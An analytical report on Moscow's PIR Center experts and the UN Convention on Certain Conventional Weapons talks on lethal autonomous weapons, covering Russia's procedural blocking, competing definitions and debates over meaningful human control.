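# PIR Center experts on lethal autonomous weapons at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

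## What is being decided in Geneva, and what part has Russia played?

The PIR Center is a non-governmental think tank in Moscow that works on nonproliferation and international security. Since about 2016 its experts, mainly Vadim Kozyulin and Andrey Malov, have written and spoken about the United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks require consensus, which Russia has repeatedly withheld, so it matters how Russian specialists reason about these weapons and how far their views differ from their government's.

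### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report drawn largely from the conference papers, reports that the 1995 laser protocol had 111 parties by May 2026. States agreed on that protocol before anyone had used such lasers in war, so it is the obvious precedent for people who want early rules on LAWS.

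Consensus here means that a text passes only if no state objects, so each of the 128 parties can veto a meeting's agenda as well as a new treaty. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Guardian report that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is fair if one sets aside the 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, which is mostly about clearing them after fighting ends.

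Delegates frame their arguments in terms of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. The fullest statement of these rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which also requires its parties to check the legality of any new weapon (the "Article 36 review"). Russia is a party to the protocol, but the United States is not.

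In cases that treaties do not cover, the Martens Clause still protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. The much newer term "meaningful human control" refers to a proposed standard, not treaty law, under which people must keep real and not merely formal control over the use of force. States have never agreed on how much control is enough.

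### From informal meetings to a draft text

The CCW's parties first discussed LAWS at annual informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. At their Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the *Final report* (2025) from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The GGE is open to all parties, and its "experts" are in practice national delegations.

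The GGE's first product was a list of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. They affirm that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that human beings remain responsible for using a weapon, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not legally binding. For years the GGE had a mandate only to discuss LAWS, but supporters of a treaty wanted it to have a mandate to negotiate a text.

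In November 2023 the parties compromised by giving the GGE until 2026 to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, without deciding what sort of instrument it would be. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered the elements in a "rolling text", a draft he revised and recirculated between sessions. UNODA lists versions from December 2025 and June 2026 for the last year alone.

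Support for moving on to negotiations grew as the draft developed. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, counted over 40 states in favour when the March 2026 session opened and over 70 when it closed, after a group of African states joined the call. Laura Varella coordinates a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty, so her count may be biased, but support clearly grew. At the same session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations thought too weak.

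The GGE finished on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026 with an agreed report. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP dispatch carried by Geo News, called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the report describes LAWS as combinations of a weapon and technological components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. It excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. States should keep LAWS under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily.

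This falls short of a legal definition, but it is a fair amount of agreement for a body that had argued about definitions for a decade. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, pointed out that the GGE had only restated general principles and agreed on no prohibitions. The ICRC also noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons was dropped from the final text despite broad support.

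### The camps before the November conference

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the GGE's text. Most states wanted a treaty, though estimates of how many vary with what is asked and who is counting. The ICRC reported more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), while the Belga news agency put the figure at nearly 100 in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Seven of these states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked for a protocol within a year. They thought the open points should be settled in negotiations and that another round of discussion would only repeat the last one. The ICRC wanted the treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people,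 and to restrict the rest.

Russia and the United States were the most influential members of the opposing camp, which holds that existing law is enough. In November 2024, Russia said that IHL already applies in full to LAWS and does not need adapting to them (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The United States gave more practical reasons in a working paper of 4 November 2026. It argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, may reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown that LAWS need new legal limits. Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules.

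Several governments took positions in between. In 2024 China supported negotiating a "concise international legal instrument", provided that states first agreed on what LAWS are. Japan told the UN that year that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that involve no human, but that it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones. The positions of France and Germany were less clear. Both had joined a call by 50 states in October 2026 for a strict negotiating mandate. At the conference, however, France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR.

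### The Seventh Review Conference

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, before discussion of the weapons began, in a dispute over the rights of observers. Observers are the organisations and other non-parties that attend CCW meetings, including the ICRC, campaign groups and the European Union.

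The dispute over observers was an old one. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia had agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental bodies were restricted. Under its terms, they could attend the official plenaries and submit papers, but each could speak only once, informally, after states had finished all their substantive business, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia argued that the chapter on observers was vague and that some observers had abused it to make political statements. Austria replied that any delegation could already raise a point of order against such a statement. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to rewrite the rules like this. The parties could not agree and met informally instead, after losing most of one of the meeting's three days.

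By the end of 2025, the CCW was having trouble finding a chair for the coming review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) attributed this to the same kind of procedural blocking. The Swiss ambassador Julian Thöni eventually took the job.

In November 2026 the parties again kept the talks going by continuing informally, but in closed meetings. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document records that the conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the convention was working. The document does not name the states that objected.

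*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed-door talks. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told each other in the corridors, but it is specific about how the drafts changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text in diplomatic drafts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

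On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Løvold writes that nobody seemed able to explain the term. During the night the treaty's supporters made a series of concessions. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements". At about two in the morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no commitment to a treaty.

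Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both terms were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected that this was a stalling tactic. Either explanation fits the known facts, since the delegation would have behaved in much the same way in both cases.

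The press accounts agree that Russia was the main obstacle, and the Guardian attributed the collapse of the all-night session to Russian objections. The United States, by contrast, proposed its own process of five more years' work on a non-binding text, though Løvold says both countries weakened the wording through the week. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Because Russia used its veto, these governments didn't have to use theirs, and the outcome doesn't show whether they would have.

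The proposals and the result compare as follows, in 日本時事新聞's reading of the conference documents:

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
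| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The GGE now has two years to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It meets next on 1 to 5 March and 30 August to 3 September 2027, and must deliver its report and recommendation in 2028. The recommendation requires consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can block it again.

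Whether this is progress is disputed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen less favorably, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu's view has some merit, because the GGE moves from collecting elements to drafting the instrument itself. The verb may also matter less than the night's bargaining suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate refers only to an instrument, so the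 loss of the word "protocol" is probably the greater concession.

### Russia's votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so Russia can vote against a resolution there but cannot block it. It has opposed every resolution on LAWS, starting with the first in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India and Mali also voted against that one. In December 2024, a resolution that set up informal consultations in New York passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, and only Belarus and North Korea voted with Russia. The December 2025 resolution passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the two earlier resolutions, voted against it, as did Israel.

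The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, held the latest vote on 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference. It voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution calling on the CCW's parties to go on to negotiate an instrument. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

Seeing figures like these, treaty supporters are tempted to leave the CCW, and Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. 日本時事新聞 objects that a treaty binds only those who join, so a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons outside the rules. Brazil's delegation had answered a version of this argument in 2024, saying that the participation of all the major powers is an advantage of the GGE but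 not an absolute value, and that it should not excuse indefinite delay.

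## Who at the PIR Center has worked on autonomous weapons, and how did they take part?

Two people have done most of the PIR Center's work on LAWS. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher, joined the center in the 1990s and by 2016 was speaking about military robots at Red Cross and UN meetings. Andrey Malov is a retired diplomat who, according to the center, led Russia's delegations at the talks. He joined the center's Advisory Board in 2018, the year he left the Foreign Ministry.

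### A researcher and a former negotiator

Kozyulin graduated in 1990 from MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow, then worked for the ministry and the newspaper Moscow News. *Kozyulin, Vadim B*, his profile on the PIR Center website, lists him as a staff member from 1994 to 2021 and a consultant since then. He is also a chief researcher at the Diplomatic Academy, the ministry's school for diplomats, and sits on an expert council on IHL at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. His listed expertise includes arms exports, Central Asia and relations with NATO, so he is a generalist in security policy, not a lawyer or an engineer.

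Malov spent 25 years at the Foreign Ministry. He served in international missions in Nagorno-Karabakh and Bosnia, moved to arms control in 1998 and at one time headed the ministry's multilateral disarmament division. According to two PIR Center profiles, *Malov, Andrey Yu* and *Andrey Malov*, he headed the Russian delegations on LAWS from 2013 to 2018, both at the informal meetings and in the GGE. The profiles aren't independent of each other, but a think tank with serving diplomats on its board is unlikely to get this wrong. The 2013 starting date is consistent with the CCW's parties agreeing that November to hold the first informal meeting, which took place in May 2014.

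Malov is now a researcher at MGIMO. His main contribution for the center is *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), published in its yearbook. The yearbook's contents page on the PIR Center website lists him as the author. In the chapter, he argues that existing law is sufficient. He often sets out Russia's position and then endorses it with a phrase such as "it is impossible not to agree", so a reader has to check in each sentence whether he is describing the policy or defending it.

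### Speaking in Geneva

Kozyulin addressed the CCW at the last of its three informal meetings of experts, on 11 to 15 April 2016. The German ambassador Michael Biontino chaired the meeting and invited 34 academics and other specialists to open the discussions. UNODA's (2016) programme lists "Vadim Kozyulin, PIR Center, Russia" as a speaker on the afternoon of 14 April, in a session on whether LAWS could destabilise particular regions or the world. The other speakers were Jayantha Dhanapala, president of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, and two researchers, Denise Garcia and Eneken Tikk-Ringas. UNODA also lists a paper under the PIR Center's name among the meeting's documents. It is almost certainly Kozyulin's, since he was the center's only speaker.

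In *Report on Activities*, Mary Wareham (2016) of Human Rights Watch summarised what Kozyulin told the delegates. She was then coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on the weapons. According to her, he warned of arms races and higher military spending, and said the weapons could fail in use if they lost contact with their operators, if an enemy jammed, intercepted or hacked them, or if their designers had made mistakes.

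Only China, Pakistan and one non-governmental group spoke in the discussion that followed. The next day, Russia's delegation called more formal talks "premature" because states still disagreed about what they were discussing. If the center's profiles are right, Malov led that delegation, so he was probably at the same meeting as Kozyulin, who attended as the chair's guest.

Kozyulin had given a fuller account of his thinking a month earlier, at an ICRC meeting in Versoix, near Geneva, attended by 20 states, including Russia, and 14 individual experts. His summary of the talk in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) is mostly a survey of Russian military robots, which he thought foreigners overrated. Popular Mechanics had written in 2014 that Russia's leaders wanted to make the country a "robot superpower", but a Moscow technical university's bulletin had put Russia 10 to 15 years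 behind the United States. Kozyulin himself noted that an American Predator drone had first fired missiles in 2001, whereas Russia still had no armed drones in 2016.

Russia had 1,780 unarmed drones in 2016, up from 180 in 2011. The two ground systems in service did radiation and chemical reconnaissance, and armed vehicles such as the Platforma-M, which carries grenade launchers and Kalashnikov rifles, were still in testing. Kozyulin concluded that the army had only remote-controlled robots, some partly autonomous, but that it could reprogram them for more autonomy later. This information predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the mass use of armed drones there.

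He seems to have written the survey largely without inside information. He named two policy documents on military robots from 2015, but both were secret. To explain how the Russian military understood autonomous weapons, he relied on the Defence Ministry's online encyclopaedia and introduced his reading of it with "I assume". He also reported the ministry's assurance that a human ultimately decides whether to use lethal force.

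Kozyulin ended with his own view of the dangers. He feared accidents, a new arms race and a loss of control over events. He recalled that railways and mobilisation plans had impressed European commanders at the end of the 19th century because they could send masses of soldiers to the front quickly. Once this process started, nobody could reverse it, and a world war followed. (His summary has the Second World War, evidently a slip for the First.) The analogy is a good warning about speed, but it has little to do with who selects the target, since fast remote-controlled robots could create the same pressure to move first.

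Kozyulin's biographies don't mention any later talk to the GGE or any place in a Russian delegation. He continued working on autonomous weapons, mainly in expert groups and at conferences.

### Expert groups and UN events

Kozyulin belongs to the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers coordinated from Berlin that wrote reports for the GGE's delegates. The panel published as a group, so its conclusions aren't necessarily his own. A newer PIR Center profile, *Vadim Kozyulin*, also lists him as an expert with the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

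Kozyulin also wrote a paper for a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in New York in August 2019. UNODA organised the workshop with two American think tanks, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, and Switzerland funded it. The organisers also commissioned papers from the American analyst Paul Scharre and Wu Jinhuai from China. In her introduction to the papers in UNODA's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the political scientist Jennifer Spindel reports that Kozyulin was worried about "hyperwar", in which machines act faster than people can decide and so weaken human control over the war as a whole. He also pointed out that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google had created most AI tools and then offered them to the military.

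The workshop covered a wider subject than the Geneva talks, including intelligence analysis, command decisions and nuclear weapons as well as LAWS. Its participants disagreed about whether existing law could deal with all of these, and they had no mandate to settle the question. Still, the invitation shows that the organisers regarded Kozyulin as a suitable Russian counterpart to an American and a Chinese specialist.

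On 9 December 2021 Kozyulin spoke on whether autonomous weapons threaten human dignity, at a round table the ICRC held at its Humanitarium in Moscow. The programme, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists him as a head of department at the Diplomatic Academy and a PIR Center consultant. Ekaterina Lapikhina, a Foreign Ministry lawyer who belongs to Russia's delegation at CCW meetings and takes part in the GGE, spoke next for the government, on the dialogue between states. An ICRC official then presented the organisation's position. The Geneva lawyer Marco Sassòli had spoken earlier on the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

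### Meetings in Moscow

The PIR Center has also brought the opposing sides together. Wareham spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the center's Moscow conference on emerging technologies on 29 September 2016. Her speech, *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies* (Wareham, 2016), called for a ban on autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. She argued that states didn't need to agree on a definition first, since treaty negotiators usually settle definitions last, once they know what they want to prohibit.

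She also contrasted Russia's position with its own 2013 warning to the UN Human Rights Council that such machines could "significantly undermine the ability of the international legal system to maintain minimal legal order". In August 2016, when more than 30 states wanted to set up the GGE, Russia called the step premature. It did not block the decision that December, so its objection was less firm than it had sounded in Moscow.

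A few months later the center's journal, Security Index, published a round table called "Combat robots: threats accounted for or unforeseen?", with Kozyulin as moderator. *Unrecognized threats of military robots*, the PIR Center's press release of 3 March 2017, sets out the main arguments. Albert Efimov, who headed the robotics centre at the Skolkovo technology foundation, thought the alarm was somewhat premature, because with the AI of the time it was hard even to imagine robots that choose their own targets. That was a reasonable view in 2017, but it depended on the state of the technology, which has since advanced.

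Andrey Grebenshchikov, a first secretary in the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, doubted that existing law was inadequate. In his view, international humanitarian law, if strictly observed, already limits how states may develop and use these systems. He cited the rules in Additional Protocol I on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Song Xinping, a professor at a military academy in Xi'an, applied the first two of these rules. He said that some LAWS fail the test of distinction, partly because they are so lethal, and that others could cause such extensive and lasting damage that using them would be disproportionate. Grebenshchikov could have accepted both points without agreeing that states need a new treaty, since a weapon that breaks existing rules is already unlawful.

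Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, asked what it would mean for people to lose control over the use of force. He complained that the discussion was still about whether an operator controls a system remotely and left out full autonomy. The complaint is strange because he had spoken at the CCW's meeting on LAWS the previous April, and the Russian text may not give his meaning exactly. The release lists a sixth participant, Tom Grant of Cambridge University, but includes none of his arguments.

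The evidence of loose translation is better in Wareham's case. Her quotation in the release closely follows her September speech, with two differences. In the speech, she says states should start "negotiating" a ban, and can do so by affirming a duty to keep meaningful human control. In the Russian release, she says they should start "discussing" a ban and determine how much control is necessary. The change from "negotiating" to the weaker "discussing" matters in the CCW, but a translator could easily have made both changes without any political purpose.

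The center later held a seminar with the Diplomatic Academy's research institute on 31 May, probably in 2019, as part of a series called Midweek Brainstorming Sessions. The PIR Center's announcement gives no year, but it mentions a Harvard project running from 2018 to 2020. It also reports that the Harvard lawyer Dustin Lewis proposed 16 points for legal reviews of weapons that use AI, and Lewis had published such a list in March 2019. The audience included officials from the Foreign Ministry and the ICRC, and academics from several Moscow institutions.

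At the seminar, Kozyulin sorted the dangers of military AI into three groups. The first arises when people no longer take part in decisions to use weapons, the second when AI upsets the strategic balance between states, and the third when it speeds up intelligence, communications and logistics so much that people have little time to make decisions. The Geneva talks deal directly only with the first, so even a strict treaty on LAWS would not address much of what worries him.

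He was still working on this wider subject in 2026. *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military artificial intelligence"; Козюлин, 2026), the slides for his seminar of 2 April, covers threats to international security and attempts at regulation. The slides open with a table that matches technologies to the strategies they encouraged, such as railways and the telegraph to the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's scheme for a quick victory by encirclement. The table repeats the historical argument he made at Versoix ten years earlier and adds aircraft and tanks. The slides are on the PIR Center's website, but the title page lists only his post at the Diplomatic Academy.

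### Influence on Russian policy

These contacts gave the center's experts many chances to be heard, but they do not show that anyone at the center wrote or changed Russia's policy on LAWS. Malov seems to have brought the state's ideas to the center instead. He first represented Russia's position and wrote about it for the center years later, with Russian working papers among his sources.

The center has since gained a closer link to the ministry. According to PIR Center's *Belousov, Andrey I*, Andrey Belousov headed the Foreign Ministry division that dealt with the CCW from 2014 to 2019 and was then Russia's deputy permanent representative in Geneva, responsible for disarmament, until 2025. He joined the center's Advisory Board in 2024, while still in that post. His biography does not indicate whether he advised the center, the center advised him, or both, or whether they ever discussed LAWS.

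The most direct claim of influence comes from Anatoly Antonov, who was Russia's ambassador in Washington at the time. He wrote in 2023 that Russian officials "always respect and pay attention to" the recommendations of PIR Center specialists, and that their expertise had been in demand at conferences reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The center reprinted his article in the same volume as Arov's *Preserving the Memory of Outstanding Professionals*. His praise is weak evidence about LAWS, because he was reviewing one of the center's own books, where compliments are expected, and the book was about nuclear weapons, the center's oldest field and the one where its advice is most likely to influence policy.

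Kozyulin's most likely influence is through teaching and advising, which is slower and harder to trace. He works where the ministry trains its diplomats, has taught a course on technology and international relations at MGIMO, and advises a parliamentary council on IHL. Some of Russia's future representatives in Geneva may have learned about the subject from him, though they may not share his fears.

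## What do PIR Center experts mean by an autonomous weapon and by human control?

Malov uses the Russian government's definition of LAWS, which covers almost no weapon now in service. In a 2018 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, another Moscow think tank, Kozyulin described LAWS more loosely as weapons that can hit targets on land, in the air and on water without human participation. Both want people to stay in control of such weapons but would let each state decide how.

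### Two definitions

Malov's chapter *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) quotes Russia's proposal, which defines LAWS as unmanned technical means that "are not munitions" and that perform combat and support tasks "without any participation of the operator". He calls this a revised definition, but Russia's working paper of March 2019 already had almost the same wording.

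He also quotes the ICRC's definition, which calls a weapon autonomous if it can perform the "critical functions" of selecting targets (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them) and attacking them without human intervention. The ICRC still used a short version of this definition in June 2026, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

If a pilot flies a drone to the battlefield and then lets it choose what to hit, the ICRC counts the drone as autonomous because it selects and attacks the target alone, but Russia does not because an operator took part in the mission. The Russian wording is oddly broad in one respect. It does not mention targets or force and it includes support tasks, so a driverless supply truck might qualify even though it does not attack anyone.

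Malov wants a definition first because he thinks that without one the talks are "doomed to remain mostly in a very speculative form". Russia has argued this for years. In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality" and blamed them on the lack of a working definition and the absence of any LAWS in operation. In 2021 the Russian Federation said further progress would be "problematic" without a common understanding.

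The argument is partly circular, because if LAWS are only machines in which no operator has any part, then hardly any exist and discussion of them has to be speculative. Malov reports the view that LAWS "in the proper meaning of the word" do not yet exist, while the ICRC writes that autonomous weapons "are already a reality". The two sides could agree about which weapons armies have and still disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist. Wareham answered in 2016 that treaty negotiators usually settle definitions last.

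Malov's other reason is his fear that a broad definition would lead to an "artificial division" of weapons into good and bad. The practical concern is clearer in Russia's own papers. In 2019 Russia opposed discussing drones as LAWS because it classed them as merely highly automated. In its 2024 contribution to a UN report, it said that states should not single out existing highly automated systems for immediate bans, and that a definition should not rest on functions alone. A narrow definition therefore keeps weapons that Russia already has out of the talks.

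Yet Malov describes autonomy much as the ICRC does. He writes that autonomy is a property of particular functions, which people can switch on or off, so a machine may steer itself without choosing its targets. He also notes that many experts see no clear technical difference between highly automated and autonomous weapons. These concessions make the narrow definition hard to defend on engineering grounds, and Malov accepts that where to draw the line is a political question for states.

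### The Harop and other hard cases

The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it or its crew finds a target, then strikes it. Kozyulin's slides of April 2026 list it among the "precursors" of LAWS and among the drones in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. According to a UNODA text that Malov's chapter reprints, either an operator on the ground or automated sensors on board locate a loitering munition's targets.

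Suppose a crew sends a Harop to circle over an area and hit any radar it detects. By the ICRC's definition it is autonomous, because its sensors select the target and nobody intervenes before it strikes. If an operator picks out the radar on a screen instead, a person has made the selection, and the attack is not autonomous. (The ICRC's definition covers weapons that "can" select targets alone, so a Harop with both modes arguably counts whichever one the crew uses.)

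Under Russia's definition, the Harop does not count as LAWS in either case. Its warhead is built into the aircraft, which makes it a munition, and Russia excludes munitions however they find their targets. This exception is hard to justify by the dangers under discussion, because whether a drone drops a bomb or has a built-in warhead doesn't affect who chose the target.

The GGE has moved towards the ICRC's approach and also describes LAWS by what they do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) specified that a weapon still counts as a LAWS if an operator sets the parameters of the target, so telling a Harop to look for radars would not exempt it. Under the final report of September 2026, a Harop would probably be exempt if the operator sent it against one known radar at a chosen moment. Shortly before the GGE adopted that report, the ICRC (2026) called the draft's description of LAWS "workable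 and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

Russia joined the consensus on the report, although it had told the UN two years earlier not to define LAWS by their functions alone. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript, shows Russia's delegate welcoming the outcome. Russia apparently accepts a functional description as long as no binding rule depends on it. The GGE also recommended its text "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so Russia can return to its own definition.

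Kozyulin's slides show why any definition is difficult. Under the heading "difficulties of definition" he lists these weapons:

- the S-400, Tor-M1 and Verba air defences
- the Iskander, Topol-M and R-36M ballistic missiles
- the Kalibr, Yakhont and Kh-101 cruise missiles
- the R-77 air-to-air missile, the KAB-250 guided bomb and the 53-65 torpedo

Some of these cases are harder than others. An intercontinental missile flies to a place that people chose before launch, so it does not select a target. A homing torpedo looks for a ship after launch, but a person has normally already decided which ship to attack. Air defences are the hardest case, because some can detect and engage incoming targets on their own, and few governments would give up that ability when a missile is seconds away.

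Every weapon on that list is a Russian or Soviet design, while five of the six "precursors" are foreign. One precursor is the AGM-158C, an American anti-ship missile that the slides call semi-autonomous. Kozyulin doesn't explain in the slides why the AGM-158C is closer to LAWS than the Yakhont, a Russian anti-ship missile.

### Malov's case against "meaningful" control

Malov calls human control over the machine a "really key element" and says that states with very different views agree on it. He objects to the word "meaningful" because deciding how much control is meaningful would, he argues, be a value judgement and "purely arbitrary". He also argues that the concept has no general basis in law and that governments could use it to pursue their own interests. For example, a state might set a standard that its own weapons meet but its rivals' do not.

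The risk of political use is real, but the first half of the argument would also count against existing IHL, which already depends on value judgements. The rule of proportionality, for example, has no formula for how much harm to civilians is excessive, yet Malov accepts it without calling it arbitrary. Proportionality, unlike "meaningful control", has a treaty text and decades of practice behind it. Malov could cite that difference in reply, but it is a reason to define the term, and he opposes a universal standard.

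Malov would instead count both direct supervision by an operator and limits set by a state as control. A state can limit a weapon's "objectives", duration and scope, which makes the weapon more predictable and compliance with the law easier. ("Objectives" is probably a translator's choice, since the Russian word for goals also means targets.) For example, a commander who allows a weapon to attack only radars, for one hour, inside a given square of desert has decided much of the result without watching the attack. Malov wants each state to choose among such methods.

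In its 2019 paper, Russia required that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" be able to intervene, change how the weapon operates and switch it off. Read literally, this would count one machine supervising another as human control. In 2024 Russia repeated the requirement, rejected "meaningful human control" by name and listed eight methods of control. These include Malov's limits on targets, time and area, along with testing, operator training, and checks on the manufacture and disposal of parts.

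Factory checks are a strange thing to call control over the use of force, but the reason may be that the Russian word *kontrol* often means inspection or verification. Delegates who all say they support human control may therefore mean quite different things by it.

The 2024 document defines LAWS as machines that work without any operator involvement, but it also recommends "continuous operator monitoring" to reduce their risks. If monitoring counts as involvement, this is inconsistent, because a weapon that follows the advice is no longer LAWS. Russia could answer that "involvement" means carrying out the mission, not watching over it, but then weapons with an attentive operator would count as LAWS, and the category would be wider than Russia usually suggests.

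In its June 2026 paper on military AI, the Russian Federation applied nearly the same list of methods to military uses of AI in general. It argued that each state sets its own forms of control, which need not be direct. It also rejected "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective concepts with no place in the discussion, although the first method on its list is to increase a system's reliability and fault tolerance. Russia seems to object more to a common international test of reliability than to reliability itself.

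In these papers, the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use is responsible for what happens, and must have the knowledge and skills to use it properly. Developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions. Malov endorses this, but he also reports Human Rights Watch's objection that it would be very hard to hold anyone accountable for unlawful acts that nobody could foresee. Naming the responsible officer in advance doesn't solve this problem, because criminal liability usually depends on what the officer knew or intended, and a commander whose weapon did something unforeseeable has a good defence.

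### Kozyulin on indirect control and the single button

Kozyulin's conclusions in April 2026 are close to Malov's. He concludes that people keep control, which his slides describe as "possibly indirect", that states choose the forms of control, and that operators must be able to stop a combat task in an emergency. Unlike Malov, he does not object to the phrase "meaningful human control" and uses it as a running title.

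At the seminar where he showed the slides, he said that AI "is merely a tool" and that responsibility for killing lies solely with humans, according to the PIR Center (2026). He argued that people who fear AI really fear the person behind it, and he ended with a slide named after Urfin Jus, the carpenter in a Soviet children's book who brings an army of wooden soldiers to life.

Kozyulin was less reassuring in 2018, when he described American programmes such as Maven, which analyses drone video, and Diamond Shield, which was to gather data from land, air and space and pass it to commanders. He expected military staffs to hand over more of the assessment to machines, and then more of the planning, because people are slower. He feared that humans would end up with "just one button to press to approve decisions made by machines". In his report on military AI a year later (PIR Center, 2019),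 he added that AI might one day make decisions itself, including strategic ones.

Kozyulin connects this worry with strategic stability, which he defines using a joint Soviet-American statement of June 1990. Relations between two powers are stable when neither has an incentive to strike first. Crisis stability means this holds even in a crisis, and arms race stability means neither side has a reason to build up its strategic forces sharply. He thinks military AI could undermine both. If leaders have only minutes to decide, and precise conventional weapons can do jobs that once needed nuclear ones, waiting becomes more dangerous.

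The mechanism is plausible, but many of his examples have little to do with autonomy. Hypersonic vehicles and low-yield nuclear bombs would shorten the time for decisions or lower the nuclear threshold even if people controlled every step. His evidence for a new arms race is mainly US military spending. According to the slides, US military research spending grew by 129% between 2010 and 2024, while the whole military budget grew by 26%. For Russia, the slides give only a figure of 687 million roubles from a 2016 report to the UN, which is far too low to be a useful comparison.

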